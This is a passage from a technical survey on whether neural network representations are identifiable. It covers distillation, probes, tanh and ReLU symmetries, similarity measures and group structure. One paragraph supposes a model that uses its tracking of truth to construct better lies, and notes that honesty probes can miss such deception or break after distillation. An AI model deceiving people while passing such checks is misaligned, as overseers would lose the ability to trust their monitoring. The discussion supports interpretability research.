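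Nielsen and colleagues tested whether the choice of distance matters in training by using distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The teacher had learned to classify images of birds into 33 classes and to predict an attribute of each image, such as the colour of the crest. They then trained linear probes to recover the attribute from the students' representations. With 33 possible attributes, random guessing is right 3% of the time.

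| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student trained with KL divergence classifies birds slightly better than its teacher, yet a linear probe can recover almost nothing about the attribute. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the distance, because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the student trained to minimise it. Part of the gap may therefore come from how well each kind of training worked.

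Matching every logit also has a drawback, since the teacher's scores for very unlikely labels may be noise that the student would do better to ignore. Nielsen and colleagues didn't test language models. They cite reports of linear similarity between networks trained with the ordinary loss, and suggest that something else, such as the early phase of training, may push networks towards similar representations even though the loss doesn't require it.

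### How closely trained models agree

In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the representations of pretrained models agree. They took pairs of models trained separately on the same data, mapped one model's representations onto the other's as closely as possible, and divided the average remaining error by the largest distance between any two representations.

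They compared four kinds of mapping. The strictest can only match coordinates one to one and flip their signs. A rigid mapping can rotate, reflect, shift and uniformly rescale the space, which preserves angles. A linear mapping can also stretch some directions more than others. The last column of the table uses independent component analysis (ICA), which looks in each model separately for axes along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible. The mapping then matches these axes one to one between models.

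| Pair of models | Coordinates only | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a small language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. Its representation passes through several further layers before it becomes an output, so the theorem of Roeder and colleagues doesn't apply. Nelson and colleagues instead prove that if two networks have the same outputs, and the layers after the representation stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, then the representations agree up to a rigid mapping, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$. This is because distances between representations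 have to approximately match distances between outputs. The error can grow quickly with $L$, since the square root is already 0.46 for $L = 0.1$.

There is reason to read Nelson and colleagues' alignment results more cautiously than they do. They call the linear alignment of the language models "excellent" and report that the autoencoders align rigidly to a similar level of error. But the language models' linear error of 0.131 is about three times the autoencoders', and allowing uneven stretching lowers the language models' error by only 13%. It lowers the autoencoders' error by 67% and 54%, so much of the difference between the autoencoders isn't rigid. The linear mapping would also look better than the rigid one by chance, because it has more adjustable values and the study measured the error on the same data it used to fit the mappings. The study also tested only one pair of language models,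 with 160 million parameters each.

ICA recovers part of what the outputs do not determine. It closes 59% of the gap between matching coordinates and the best rigid mapping for the first pair of autoencoders, and 25% for the language models. Individual coordinates can therefore be partly reproducible if we assume that the right axes are the independent ones.

A representation can be reproducible without being correct. Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, where every training run gives the same representation, from structural identifiability, where the representation matches the real factors that produced the data. For example, a hundred runs could all learn the same axis, but that axis could mix a cell's biology with effects of the microscope that photographed it. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how the data were produced, which agreement between models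 can't provide.

### Reading a value from a direction

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a language model's final representation and reports that the model has a direction for honesty. If the probe works, a suitable probe will also work on any other model with exactly the same outputs. If the researcher also claims that the honesty direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction for flattery, that claim depends on the choice of inner product, so the researcher should say which one they used and why.

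Such a probe survives because its reading is a weighted sum of log-odds between tokens. This follows from the diversity condition, under which any weight vector is a weighted sum of differences between output vectors. In the example, the probe (1, −1) is the output vector of "yes" minus that of "maybe", and its readings of 1 and −1 are the log-odds of "yes" against "maybe" for the two texts. Anyone with the exact token probabilities could calculate the same readings without looking inside the model, which limits what the probe can reveal.

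A probe on the final representation therefore can't detect a goal that has no effect on the next-token probabilities for the texts in question. It can still be useful, because it may combine hundreds of log-odds, many of them for tokens that would almost never be sampled. But differences in those log-odds barely affect KL divergence. If a developer replaces a model with a distilled copy and checks only that the copy's answers look the same, a probe for honesty may stop working, and retraining the probe may not help.

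We also can't tell from a working probe what the model does with the information. To predict what a liar will write next, a model has to keep track of what is true. A truth probe could therefore work equally well on a model that states the truth whenever it can and on one that uses the truth to construct better lies. To distinguish these models, we have to change the representation along the probe's direction and see how the answers change, or compare the models' behaviour in situations where honesty would put them at a disadvantage.

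Researchers often read concepts from the middle layers, which may hold information that doesn't affect the next-token prediction. The linear theorem doesn't cover those layers, and the rigid theorem covers them only if the later layers nearly preserve distances.

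## Networks that compute the same function with different internal geometry

Hidden layers have more freedom than the final representation, because later weights can undo many kinds of change. The simplest example is a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, which computes

$$f(x) = s + \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j).$$

Neuron $j$ computes its activation by multiplying the inputs by its incoming weights $w_j$, adding a bias $b_j$ and applying a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. The outgoing weight $a_j$ sets how much the activation contributes to the output, and $s$ is a constant. Two common choices for $\sigma$ are tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which is $\max(0, z)$.

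### Swaps, sign flips and rescalings

Some changes to the weights leave the output the same for every possible input:

- We can list the neurons in a different order.
- In a tanh network, we can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$.
- In a ReLU network, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any $c > 0$ and divide its outgoing weight by $c$.

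A tanh network with 10 neurons has at least $10! \times 2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent sets of weights. In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that there are no others if the network is irreducible. A network is irreducible if every neuron has a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero outgoing weight, and no two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones. Sussmann also showed that a tanh network is irreducible exactly when no smaller tanh network computes the same function.

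*Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives an elementary proof that if two irreducible networks compute the same function, each neuron in one matches a neuron in the other, up to a sign flip. The difference between the two networks is a weighted sum of tanh curves plus a constant, and it equals zero everywhere. Tanh curves with different weights and biases (ignoring sign) are linearly independent, so the difference can be zero only if each neuron's term cancels with a matching term from the other network.

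*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extends the result to tanh networks with many layers, under conditions that nearly all sets of weights satisfy.

Bioli and colleagues also prove that the functions of irreducible networks with $n$ neurons form a smooth surface, on which nearby functions have nearby weights once we allow for swaps and flips. In classifiers, by contrast, nearly equal outputs didn't guarantee similar final representations. The theorem gives no threshold for how close two functions must be before their weights are close, and it fails near reducible networks. For example, $100\tanh(x + 0.0001) - 100\tanh(x)$ never exceeds 0.01, so its output is almost the same as that of a network with all its weights at zero, even though its outgoing weights are 100 and −100.

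### Redundant neurons

Sussmann's theorem doesn't cover networks with redundant neurons. Suppose a network has two tanh neurons and computes $2\tanh(x)$, which needs only one. The spare neuron can have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weights. It can also have a constant activation, with the output constant $s$ cancelling its contribution. Or both neurons can compute $\tanh(x)$, with outgoing weights of $2 - t$ and $t$ for any number $t$. There are infinitely many such networks, so the finite group of swaps and flips can't turn one into all the others.

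*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) works out these larger equivalence classes with a canonicalisation algorithm. The algorithm removes redundant neurons by merging duplicates and absorbing constants, then flips signs until the remaining incoming weights are positive, and finally sorts the neurons. Two tanh networks of the same size compute the same function exactly when the algorithm gives the same result for both. We can also run it backwards to list every network in the class.

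The equivalent versions of an irreducible network are isolated points, so we can't move gradually from one to another without changing the function. If a network has a spare neuron, we can gradually replace another neuron with it and keep the function the same. While the spare neuron's outgoing weight is zero, we give it the same incoming weights as the neuron it will replace. We then gradually transfer the outgoing weight to it, and finally clear the old neuron. Farrugia-Roberts proves that such paths connect all the equivalent versions of any reducible network. If at least half the neurons are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two versions.

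Randomly chosen weights are almost never exactly reducible, so it may seem safe to ignore these networks. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts argues that it may favour reducible networks because they are simple. Sometimes gradual training can't avoid them. In an irreducible network with one input and one output, the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can't change sign without passing through zero. Bioli and colleagues show that the surface for $n$ neurons therefore has $n + 1$ separate pieces, which differ in how many of these products are positive. (With more inputs or outputs, there is only one piece.)

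### ReLU networks without spare neurons

In ReLU networks, even two minimal networks can differ by more than swaps and rescalings. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give the example of a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 at $x = -1$ to 1 at $x = 0$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Two formulas for it are

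$$\max(0, x+1) - 2\max(0, x) + \max(0, x-1),$$
$$\max(0, -x-1) - 2\max(0, -x) + \max(0, -x+1).$$

Each term is one neuron. The tent has three corners and a ReLU neuron makes only one, so three neurons is the minimum. All the neurons in the first network are active to the right of their corners, and all those in the second are active to the left, so reordering or positive rescaling can't turn one network into the other.

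| Input | Output of both | Activations, rightward network | Activations, leftward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The functions agree because $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$. Reversing the three neurons therefore changes the output by $(x+1) - 2x + (x-1)$, which is zero. Theiss and colleagues show that a wider set of symmetries does connect the two networks. For each original neuron, we first add a copy with the opposite outgoing weight and a reversed version. The contributions of these six new neurons sum to zero. Each original neuron cancels with its copy, and removing those three pairs leaves only the reversed neurons, which are the second network.

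This depends on a coincidence in the weights. If the middle outgoing weight were −2.1, reversing all three neurons would change the output by $0.1x$. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that typical ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no symmetries beyond swaps and rescalings, and that the exceptions involve groups of neurons that add up to a linear function. According to the paper, no general description of the symmetries appears to be known for networks with more hidden layers.

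### Measuring the geometry of a layer

Researchers often compare hidden layers by looking at how similar a network's activations are for different inputs. The representational similarity matrix (RSM) lists the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs. In the rightward tent network, the activations for inputs 0 and 1 have an inner product of $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 2$. In the leftward network, it is 0.

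Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score that compares two such matrices. We first subtract each neuron's average activation over the inputs, then calculate the two matrices $K$ and $L$, and finally compute

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

This is the cosine between the two matrices, each treated as a long list of numbers. The table shows which changes to the activations each method ignores. It also includes the canonical correlation used earlier for final representations.

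| Change to the activations | RSM | CKA | Canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection, including swaps and sign flips | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | Changes | Ignores | Ignores |
| Adding the same list of numbers for every input | Changes | Ignores | Ignores |
| Stretching one neuron more than the others | Changes | Changes | Ignores |

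Swaps and sign flips don't affect the RSM, so by Sussmann's theorem all irreducible tanh networks that compute the same function have the same RSM. ReLU networks don't have this guarantee, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight preserves the function but quadruples the neuron's contribution to every inner product.

Two networks can look alike under one measure and different under another. Theiss and colleagues compare RSMs by the correlation between their entries above the diagonal. For the two tent networks and the three inputs in the table, that correlation is −0.5, but CKA is 0.95. Much of the difference between the two RSMs comes from which inputs leave the neurons silent, and subtracting the averages, as CKA does, removes most of it.

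### Same function, different geometry, and the reverse

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed in *Not all solutions are created equal* that two networks without a nonlinear $\sigma$ can compute the same function with different geometry, or different functions with similar geometry.

Theiss and colleagues found that ReLU networks allow this double dissociation too. They trained 1,000 networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, a task with four inputs where the answer is 1 if an input's two coordinates have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. Of these, 296 solved the task, and their solutions fell into six types. Three types, which we can call diagonal, use only the difference between the coordinates, and the other three, which we can call anti-diagonal, use only their sum.

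The next table shows one network of each kind, with the scale simplified. The diagonal network's neurons are $\max(0, u)$ and $\max(0, u+1)$, with $u = (x_2 - x_1)/2$. The anti-diagonal network's neurons are $\max(0, v+1)$ and $\max(0, v)$, with $v = (x_1 + x_2)/2$.

| Input | Answer | Diagonal activations | Anti-diagonal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
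| (−1, 1) | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |

The diagonal network produces identical activations for the two inputs whose answer is 0, while the anti-diagonal network does so for the two whose answer is 1. Their RSMs have a correlation of −0.03. The two networks agree on the four training inputs but don't compute the same function. At (0, 0), for example, the diagonal network answers 0 and the anti-diagonal network answers 1.

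We can change a network's internal geometry without changing its function by adding neurons that cancel. Suppose we give the diagonal network two extra neurons that both compute $2\max(0, v+1)$, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. They never affect the output, but their activations dominate the RSM.

| Networks compared | Same function? | Correlation of RSMs |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, and diagonal with extra neurons | Yes | 0.09 |
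| Anti-diagonal, and diagonal with extra neurons | No | 0.99 |

An even simpler way to change the function but keep the geometry is to reverse the sign of every outgoing weight and the output constant. This flips every answer without changing the hidden layer.

This second direction is more surprising under some definitions of similar representations than under others. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity by how well one can reconstruct the input from each representation. Under that definition, similar representations guarantee similar performance on every task derived from the input. The two results are compatible because a hidden layer can contain enough information for a task even if the network's own outgoing weights don't perform that task.

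### How much the geometry can vary

Theiss and colleagues prove that adding neurons widens the range of possible RSM correlations with any fixed reference, until the range reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. For a ReLU network and 100 typical images with at least 99 pixels each, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach that limit. A network computing the same function can then have an RSM whose correlation with the reference is as close as we like to 1 or −1. The reference could come from a recording of brain activity, so a high correlation with a brain doesn't prove that the network computes what the brain does.

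This also weakens one explanation of why separately trained networks often have similar representations, namely that harder tasks have fewer solutions. If developers use larger networks for harder tasks, those networks also have more room to vary.

Theiss and colleagues ask which of the networks that compute the same function has the smallest sum of squared weights. This addresses the objection that pairs of cancelling neurons are contrived and that training would hardly ever produce them. Cancelling neurons add to the sum without contributing to the function, so the network with the smallest sum leaves them out. Minimizing the sum also fixes the scale of each remaining neuron. If the product of the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights has to stay at 4, sizes of 2 and 2 give $4 + 4 = 8$, while sizes of 4 and 1 give $16 + 1 = 17$.

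Under certain conditions, which all six XOR types meet, this rule allows only one RSM for each function, however many neurons are available, so a difference in geometry does imply a difference in function. Each feature then counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. Many developers penalise large weights during training, which moves networks toward this minimum, but training needn't reach it exactly. Braun and colleagues find that networks robust to noise in their weights also have much less freedom in how they represent a task.

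### Inputs with symmetries

Geometry can also vary without any spare neurons. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one preferred direction, and its activation falls to zero 90 degrees away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but we can rotate all four together by any angle $\varphi$.

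Suppose we test the network with north, east, south and west. If the preferred directions are also north, east, south and west, each input activates only one neuron, and the inner product between neighbouring inputs is zero. If we rotate the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons at about 0.71, and the inner product becomes 0.5. For a rotation by $\varphi$, between 0 and 90 degrees, it is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in every case, so the RSM changes without any change in what the neurons encode.

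The result also depends on the test inputs. If we had used north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west instead, the unrotated neurons would have had the inner products of 0.5, and the rotated ones would have had zeros.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that rotating a code like this never changes how well it can perform a task, as long as all directions are equally common and the task treats them alike. The readout may need to rotate too. The full RSM stays the same only if rotating the inputs rotates or reflects the activations, which it doesn't here. They also show that a network can drift between such codes during training, so its RSM keeps changing although the code remains functionally equivalent. The same problem appears in networks trained on images.

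The rotation can matter if the directions aren't all equivalent for the task. For instance, a network that must be especially accurate about north might do better with some preferred directions than with others.

### The same picture from orderly and fractured networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that some internal differences matter a lot even when the outputs are identical. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. We can also draw each hidden neuron's activation as a picture to see how the network builds the final image.

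Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked. They converted it to an ordinary layered network without changing its computation, and trained the second network by gradient descent to draw the same image. The bred network's neurons show regular patterns that later neurons reuse, while the trained network's neurons are disorganised. They call this disorganisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that changing one thing also changes others that should be independent.

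When Kumar and colleagues then varied individual weights, changes to the bred network were much better at varying one underlying concept of the picture at a time. The researchers suggest that fractured representations could also make large models worse at generalising, creative work and learning new things. For example, if a model has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, learning a better method for one wouldn't improve the other.

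The experiment shows that networks with identical outputs can respond very differently to editing. It doesn't show that large models are fractured, or that fracture causes their failures. The networks are tiny, and they differ in history as well as training algorithm. The bred network grew gradually from simpler ones, while the trained network had a fixed structure and a single target image. Kumar and colleagues present their claim about large models as a hypothesis, and don't blame gradient descent in general.

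### When internal differences matter

If a network's weights will never change and we only want to predict its outputs, the differences between equivalent versions are only differences in description. But editing and further training change the weights, and the same change can affect two equivalent networks differently.

A single ReLU neuron with incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $a$ computes $\max(0, x)$ both when $w = a = 1$ and when $w = 10$ and $a = 0.1$. Its slope for positive $x$ is $wa$, which a small step of gradient descent changes in proportion to $w^2 + a^2$.

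| Incoming and outgoing weights | Slope now | Slope after adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight | Relative effect of a small gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 100 |

The second version learns about 50 times as fast with the same data and step size. Similarly, rewards with the same best policy can lead an agent to learn differently.

Experiments that silence neurons have the same problem. If two neurons cancel each other's contributions to the output, silencing one can change the output drastically, which would suggest that the neuron is important, even though removing both would change nothing.

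As with rewards, which networks are equivalent depends on what we want to preserve. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes this point about fractured representations. More representations are equivalent if we require only the same outputs on ordinary data than if we also require the same responses to interventions. Fractured representations are equivalent to unfractured ones by the first standard but not the second.

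Researchers still disagree about whether large language models have this problem. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that models trained on massive datasets are under extreme pressure to represent independent parts of the world separately, because this takes far fewer dimensions. For example, ten independent yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, but a model that gives each fact its own direction needs only ten dimensions. This is a good reason to expect some separation, but it doesn't rule out fracture, because a model with spare dimensions could still store the same fact in several places.

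*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries more directly to train networks to be less fractured. It adds a second training objective, based on an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input), to encourage regular patterns like those found in Picbreeder networks. Like the penalty on large weights, this objective pushes training toward some equivalent networks over others. We can't tell from their present outputs whether the favored networks are better. We would have to compare them with equally accurate networks on new data, after edits, and after further training.

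## Whether input changes act as a group on learned representations

We can also keep a network's weights fixed, change its inputs, and see how the representation changes. Suppose the input is a picture of a red cup. Turning the cup's colour by 30 degrees around the colour wheel and then by another 60 is the same as turning it by 90, and a further 270 degrees restores the original. These colour changes form a group. If the network's activations change in a matching way, each turn corresponds to an operation on the activations, and applying the 30-degree operation and then the 60-degree one has the same effect as applying the 90-degree one.

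Let $s$ be a state of the world, $\tau$ a change to it, and $\psi(s)$ the network's representation of it. The hypothesis is that every change $\tau$ has an operator $\rho_\tau$ on representations such that

$$\psi(\tau s) = \rho_\tau\,\psi(s), \qquad \rho_{\tau_2\tau_1} = \rho_{\tau_2}\,\rho_{\tau_1}.$$

The first equation is equivariance, as defined for moral evaluations, and the second requires the operators to compose in the same way as the input changes. If both hold, we can recolour the cup by editing activations, without a new picture.

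### Symmetry-based disentanglement

In 2018 Higgins and colleagues used this hypothesis to define a disentangled representation, one whose separate parts track separate features of the world. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, restate the definition. Suppose the group splits into independent parts $G_1, \ldots, G_n$, such as horizontal and vertical moves. A representation is disentangled with respect to that split if three conditions hold:

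- The group acts on the representation.
- Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the matching change.
- The representation splits into parts $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$, and each $G_i$ changes only $Z_i$.

The linear version also requires each change to act on its part as a matrix.

For example, suppose a disc moves around a screen with seven columns and seven rows. When it moves off one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. If we number the columns and rows from 0 to 6, the pair $(x, y)$ is a disentangled representation, because a step to the right changes only $x$. It isn't linear, though. A linear operator on a single number multiplies it by some constant $a$. Seven steps to the right bring the disc back to where it started, so $a^7 = 1$. The only real solution is $a = 1$, which leaves $x$ unchanged.

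We can fix this by placing the columns around a circle, with column $x$ at $(\cos(2\pi x/7), \sin(2\pi x/7))$. A step to the right is then a rotation by about 51 degrees, which a matrix can perform. The rows need a second circle, so the linear version needs four numbers to describe a world with two coordinates. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that two numbers are never enough for a linear version in this kind of world.

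They also prove that still images can't determine how the group acts. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue, and pressing a button changes its colour. The colours might cycle from red to green to blue, or from red to blue to green. Both orders produce the same pictures, so a learner can't work out what the button does from still pictures alone, however many it has. It needs pictures from before and after each press.

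### What ordinary training finds

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each image into a few numbers, with a penalty that keeps them close to a simple distribution. In *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020) tested whether a standard VAE and five popular variants learn linear disentangled representations of the moving disc. After training each network on still images, they looked for rotation matrices that predict how the network's four numbers change when the disc moves. They compared these networks with ForwardVAE, a method from Caselles-Dupré and colleagues that trains on the moves and learns a matrix for each one.

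| Measure | ForwardVAE | Standard VAE and its variants |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the predicted representation, relative to the typical distance between representations | 0.054 | 0.161 to 0.614 |
| Error in the angle of rotation, in radians (the true angle is 0.924) | 0.009 | 0.051 to 0.260 |
| Independence of horizontal and vertical moves (1 is best) | 0.926 | 0.289 to 0.814 |

The ordinary methods' results also varied a lot between runs. Painter and colleagues conclude that such networks don't generally learn linear disentangled representations unless the training objective is changed to favour them.

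The independence score is stricter than the definition. It measures whether horizontal and vertical moves shift the representation in perpendicular directions, but two parts of a representation can be independent without being perpendicular. The search for rotation matrices could also miss an action that isn't linear. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues found that an ordinary method had learned the disc's two coordinates. They could then train a separate network to predict the moves, including the jumps from edge to edge. So the group acted on that representation, at least approximately, but not by matrices.

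Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022) later supported the main finding in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, using a measure built directly from the definition. They take the representations of an object in many positions, undo each known change with its matrix, and measure how far apart the results are. If the representation is equivariant, the results are all the same point. Most of the common VAE methods failed this test too, but methods designed for the purpose did much better with only a few labelled changes.

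Those methods still required the group to be specified in advance. In *Homomorphism Autoencoder*, Keurti, Pan and colleagues (2023) dropped this requirement. Their network receives an image, a signal that identifies the action, and the next image, and learns a matrix for each signal. Training it only to predict the next representation can fail, because a network that represents every image identically makes perfect predictions. They therefore train it to predict two steps ahead and to reconstruct the images.

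### Four ways group structure can be missing

When a test finds no group structure, the explanation may lie in the change, the encoder, the kind of operator, or the fitting.

Some changes have no inverse. Suppose two pixels have brightness 10 and 0, and each blur moves both of them halfway to their average. The first blur gives 7.5 and 2.5, and the second gives 6.25 and 3.75. Two blurs make a stronger blur, but no amount of blurring sharpens the picture. A family of changes that we can compose but not always undo is called a semigroup. In exact arithmetic we could reverse a blur by doubling the difference between the pixels, though that operation isn't a blur. After ten blurs the difference is about 0.01, and an image file that stores whole numbers records both pixels as 5, so we can no longer tell which was brighter.

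The encoder can also give two states the same representation when their representations would differ after the change. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, preprint, September 2026) gives the example of a network that receives two numbers $(u, v)$ and keeps only $u$. It can report $u$ perfectly. The states (1, 2) and (1, 5) both have the representation 1, but swapping the numbers changes their representations to 2 and 5. No operator can turn 1 into both 2 and 5, so no operator on the representations matches the swap, even though swapping twice restores the original state.

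Sometimes an action exists but isn't linear. Sun considers a representation of hue $h$ by the three numbers $(\cos h, \sin h, \cos 2h)$. These determine the hue, so each turn of the colour wheel has a matching operator on the representation. A turn of 45 degrees changes the third number to $-\sin 2h$. We can calculate this from the first two numbers as $-2\sin h\cos h$, but a weighted sum of the three numbers can't predict it at all, because $\sin 2h$ is uncorrelated with all three around the circle. If we add $\sin 2h$ as a fourth number, every turn becomes a matrix that rotates the first pair by the angle of the turn and the second pair by twice that angle.

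Finally, the fitted operators may be inaccurate. Suppose an operator fitted to 45-degree turns actually turns the hue by 40 degrees, and one fitted to 90-degree turns actually turns it by 88. Applying the first operator twice turns the hue by 80 degrees, 8 less than the second does, even though the true operators might still compose perfectly.

### When matching operators exist

The swap example fails because two states with the same representation end up with different ones. Sun shows that this is the only obstacle. An operator for $\tau$ exists exactly when, for all states $s_1$ and $s_2$,

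$$\psi(s_1) = \psi(s_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; \psi(\tau s_1) = \psi(\tau s_2).$$

If this holds, we can define $\rho_\tau$ by taking any state with the given representation, applying the change, and encoding the result. The condition guarantees that the choice of state makes no difference. If it holds for every change in the family, the operators compose automatically:

$$\rho_{\tau_2}\rho_{\tau_1}\psi(s) = \rho_{\tau_2}\psi(\tau_1 s) = \psi(\tau_2\tau_1 s) = \rho_{\tau_2\tau_1}\psi(s).$$

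The amount of information the encoder discards matters less than whether the representation after the change depends on that information. For the network that keeps only $u$, doubling both numbers has a well-defined effect on the representation, because the new $u$ depends only on the old one.

When the condition fails, we can still ask how good the best operator is. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are independent, with an average of 0 and a typical size of 1. After a swap, the best guess for the new representation is 0, with a typical error of 1. Leaving the representation unchanged gives a typical error of $\sqrt{2}$, so the best operator removes only 29% of the error. Sun derives a general formula for linear encoders that gives this figure. The formula is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting scores, since its predictions for real vision networks were 0.40 to 0.65 too high on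 a scale where 1 is perfect.

A network can meet the existence condition trivially. If no two states share a representation, it meets the condition for every possible change. If all states share one representation, it also meets the condition, with operators that do nothing. So the claim that a group acts on a representation can be nearly uninformative, like the claim that an equivalence relation comes from some group, which is true of every equivalence relation. The claim becomes informative when the operators are simple, for example when one matrix rotates the hue of every object.

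### Why a failed composition test proves little

To show that input changes do not act as a group on a learned representation, we need two states that have the same representation before a change and different representations after it. Sun argues that fitting an operator for each change and checking whether the operators compose tests only the fitted operators, because the true operators always compose if they exist.

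Errors can build up even when every fitted operator is fairly accurate. If each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the true change never increases the distance between two representations, then $n$ steps give an error of at most $n\varepsilon$. If the true change stretches distances, the error can grow exponentially in $n$.

Sun measured this build-up in a small image network by splitting a fixed total change into steps. A score of 1 means the operators had the same effect on the network's output as changing the picture itself, and 0 means they did no better than leaving the activations unchanged.

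| Total change | One operator | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue turned by 90 degrees | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.45 | not tested |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

The blurs compose almost exactly when applied to the pictures, so the falling scores in the second row come from the representation or the fitted operators. Applying the operator for an eighth of the blur once scored 0.60, higher than applying it eight times. Most of the blur's effect on the output evidently comes early, and the later steps added more error than they removed.

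Passing a composition test also proves little, because operators that do nothing compose perfectly. In Sun's experiments, the simplest linear operators gave the most consistent results however the change was split, but they reproduced the real change least accurately.

### Hue and blur in vision networks

Sun also tested the existence condition directly in four pretrained vision networks. The test finds the 1% of image pairs with the most similar outputs, applies the same change to both images in each pair, and counts how many pairs remain as similar as before. If the change scrambled the outputs completely, about 1% of the pairs would remain as similar. The results were 25% to 46% for hue changes and 58% to 82% for blur.

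Sun concludes that the condition holds approximately. That is generous for hue, where more than half of the pairs failed the test, though the test uses a sharp cut-off, so a pair fails even if it separates only slightly. Sun says the figures for blur are higher because blurring merges states. But in the one network where Sun measured distances between outputs, blurring slightly increased them, so that explanation is uncertain.

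The preprint's clearest evidence of group structure comes from rendered shapes whose hue goes once around the colour wheel. The activations trace a closed loop, which we can write as a sum of circular motions that go around once, twice, three times and so on. The first two motions accounted for 84% to 88% of the variation and lay in nearly the same planes for every shape. This is close to what we'd expect if turning the colour wheel acted on the activations as a pair of rotations.

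Training didn't create this pattern. On one measure of how cleanly the activations followed it, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868. The pixels already change in a regular way as the hue rotates, and much of that regularity survives in a network with random weights. Finding group structure in a trained network therefore doesn't by itself show that the network learned it.

How well the operators work depends on the task. Starting from a fixed hue, operators built from a few circular motions predicted the activations at other hues with an error of 0.17% to 0.40%. But when Sun rotated the hue from starting points that hadn't been used for fitting, the best of the operators that treat every hue alike did worse than leaving the activations unchanged. A more complicated method reads the current hue from the activations, then applies an operator fitted to that 40-degree section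 of the colour wheel. It did 1.55 to 15.9 times better than leaving the activations unchanged.

On photographs, Sun tested linear operators at four depths in each network and scored them by their effect on the network's output. The table compares the shallowest of these layers with the third. It omits the deepest, where the edited activations can't affect the output in two of the networks.

| Network | Hue, first layer tested | Hue, third | Blur, first layer tested | Blur, third |
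|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
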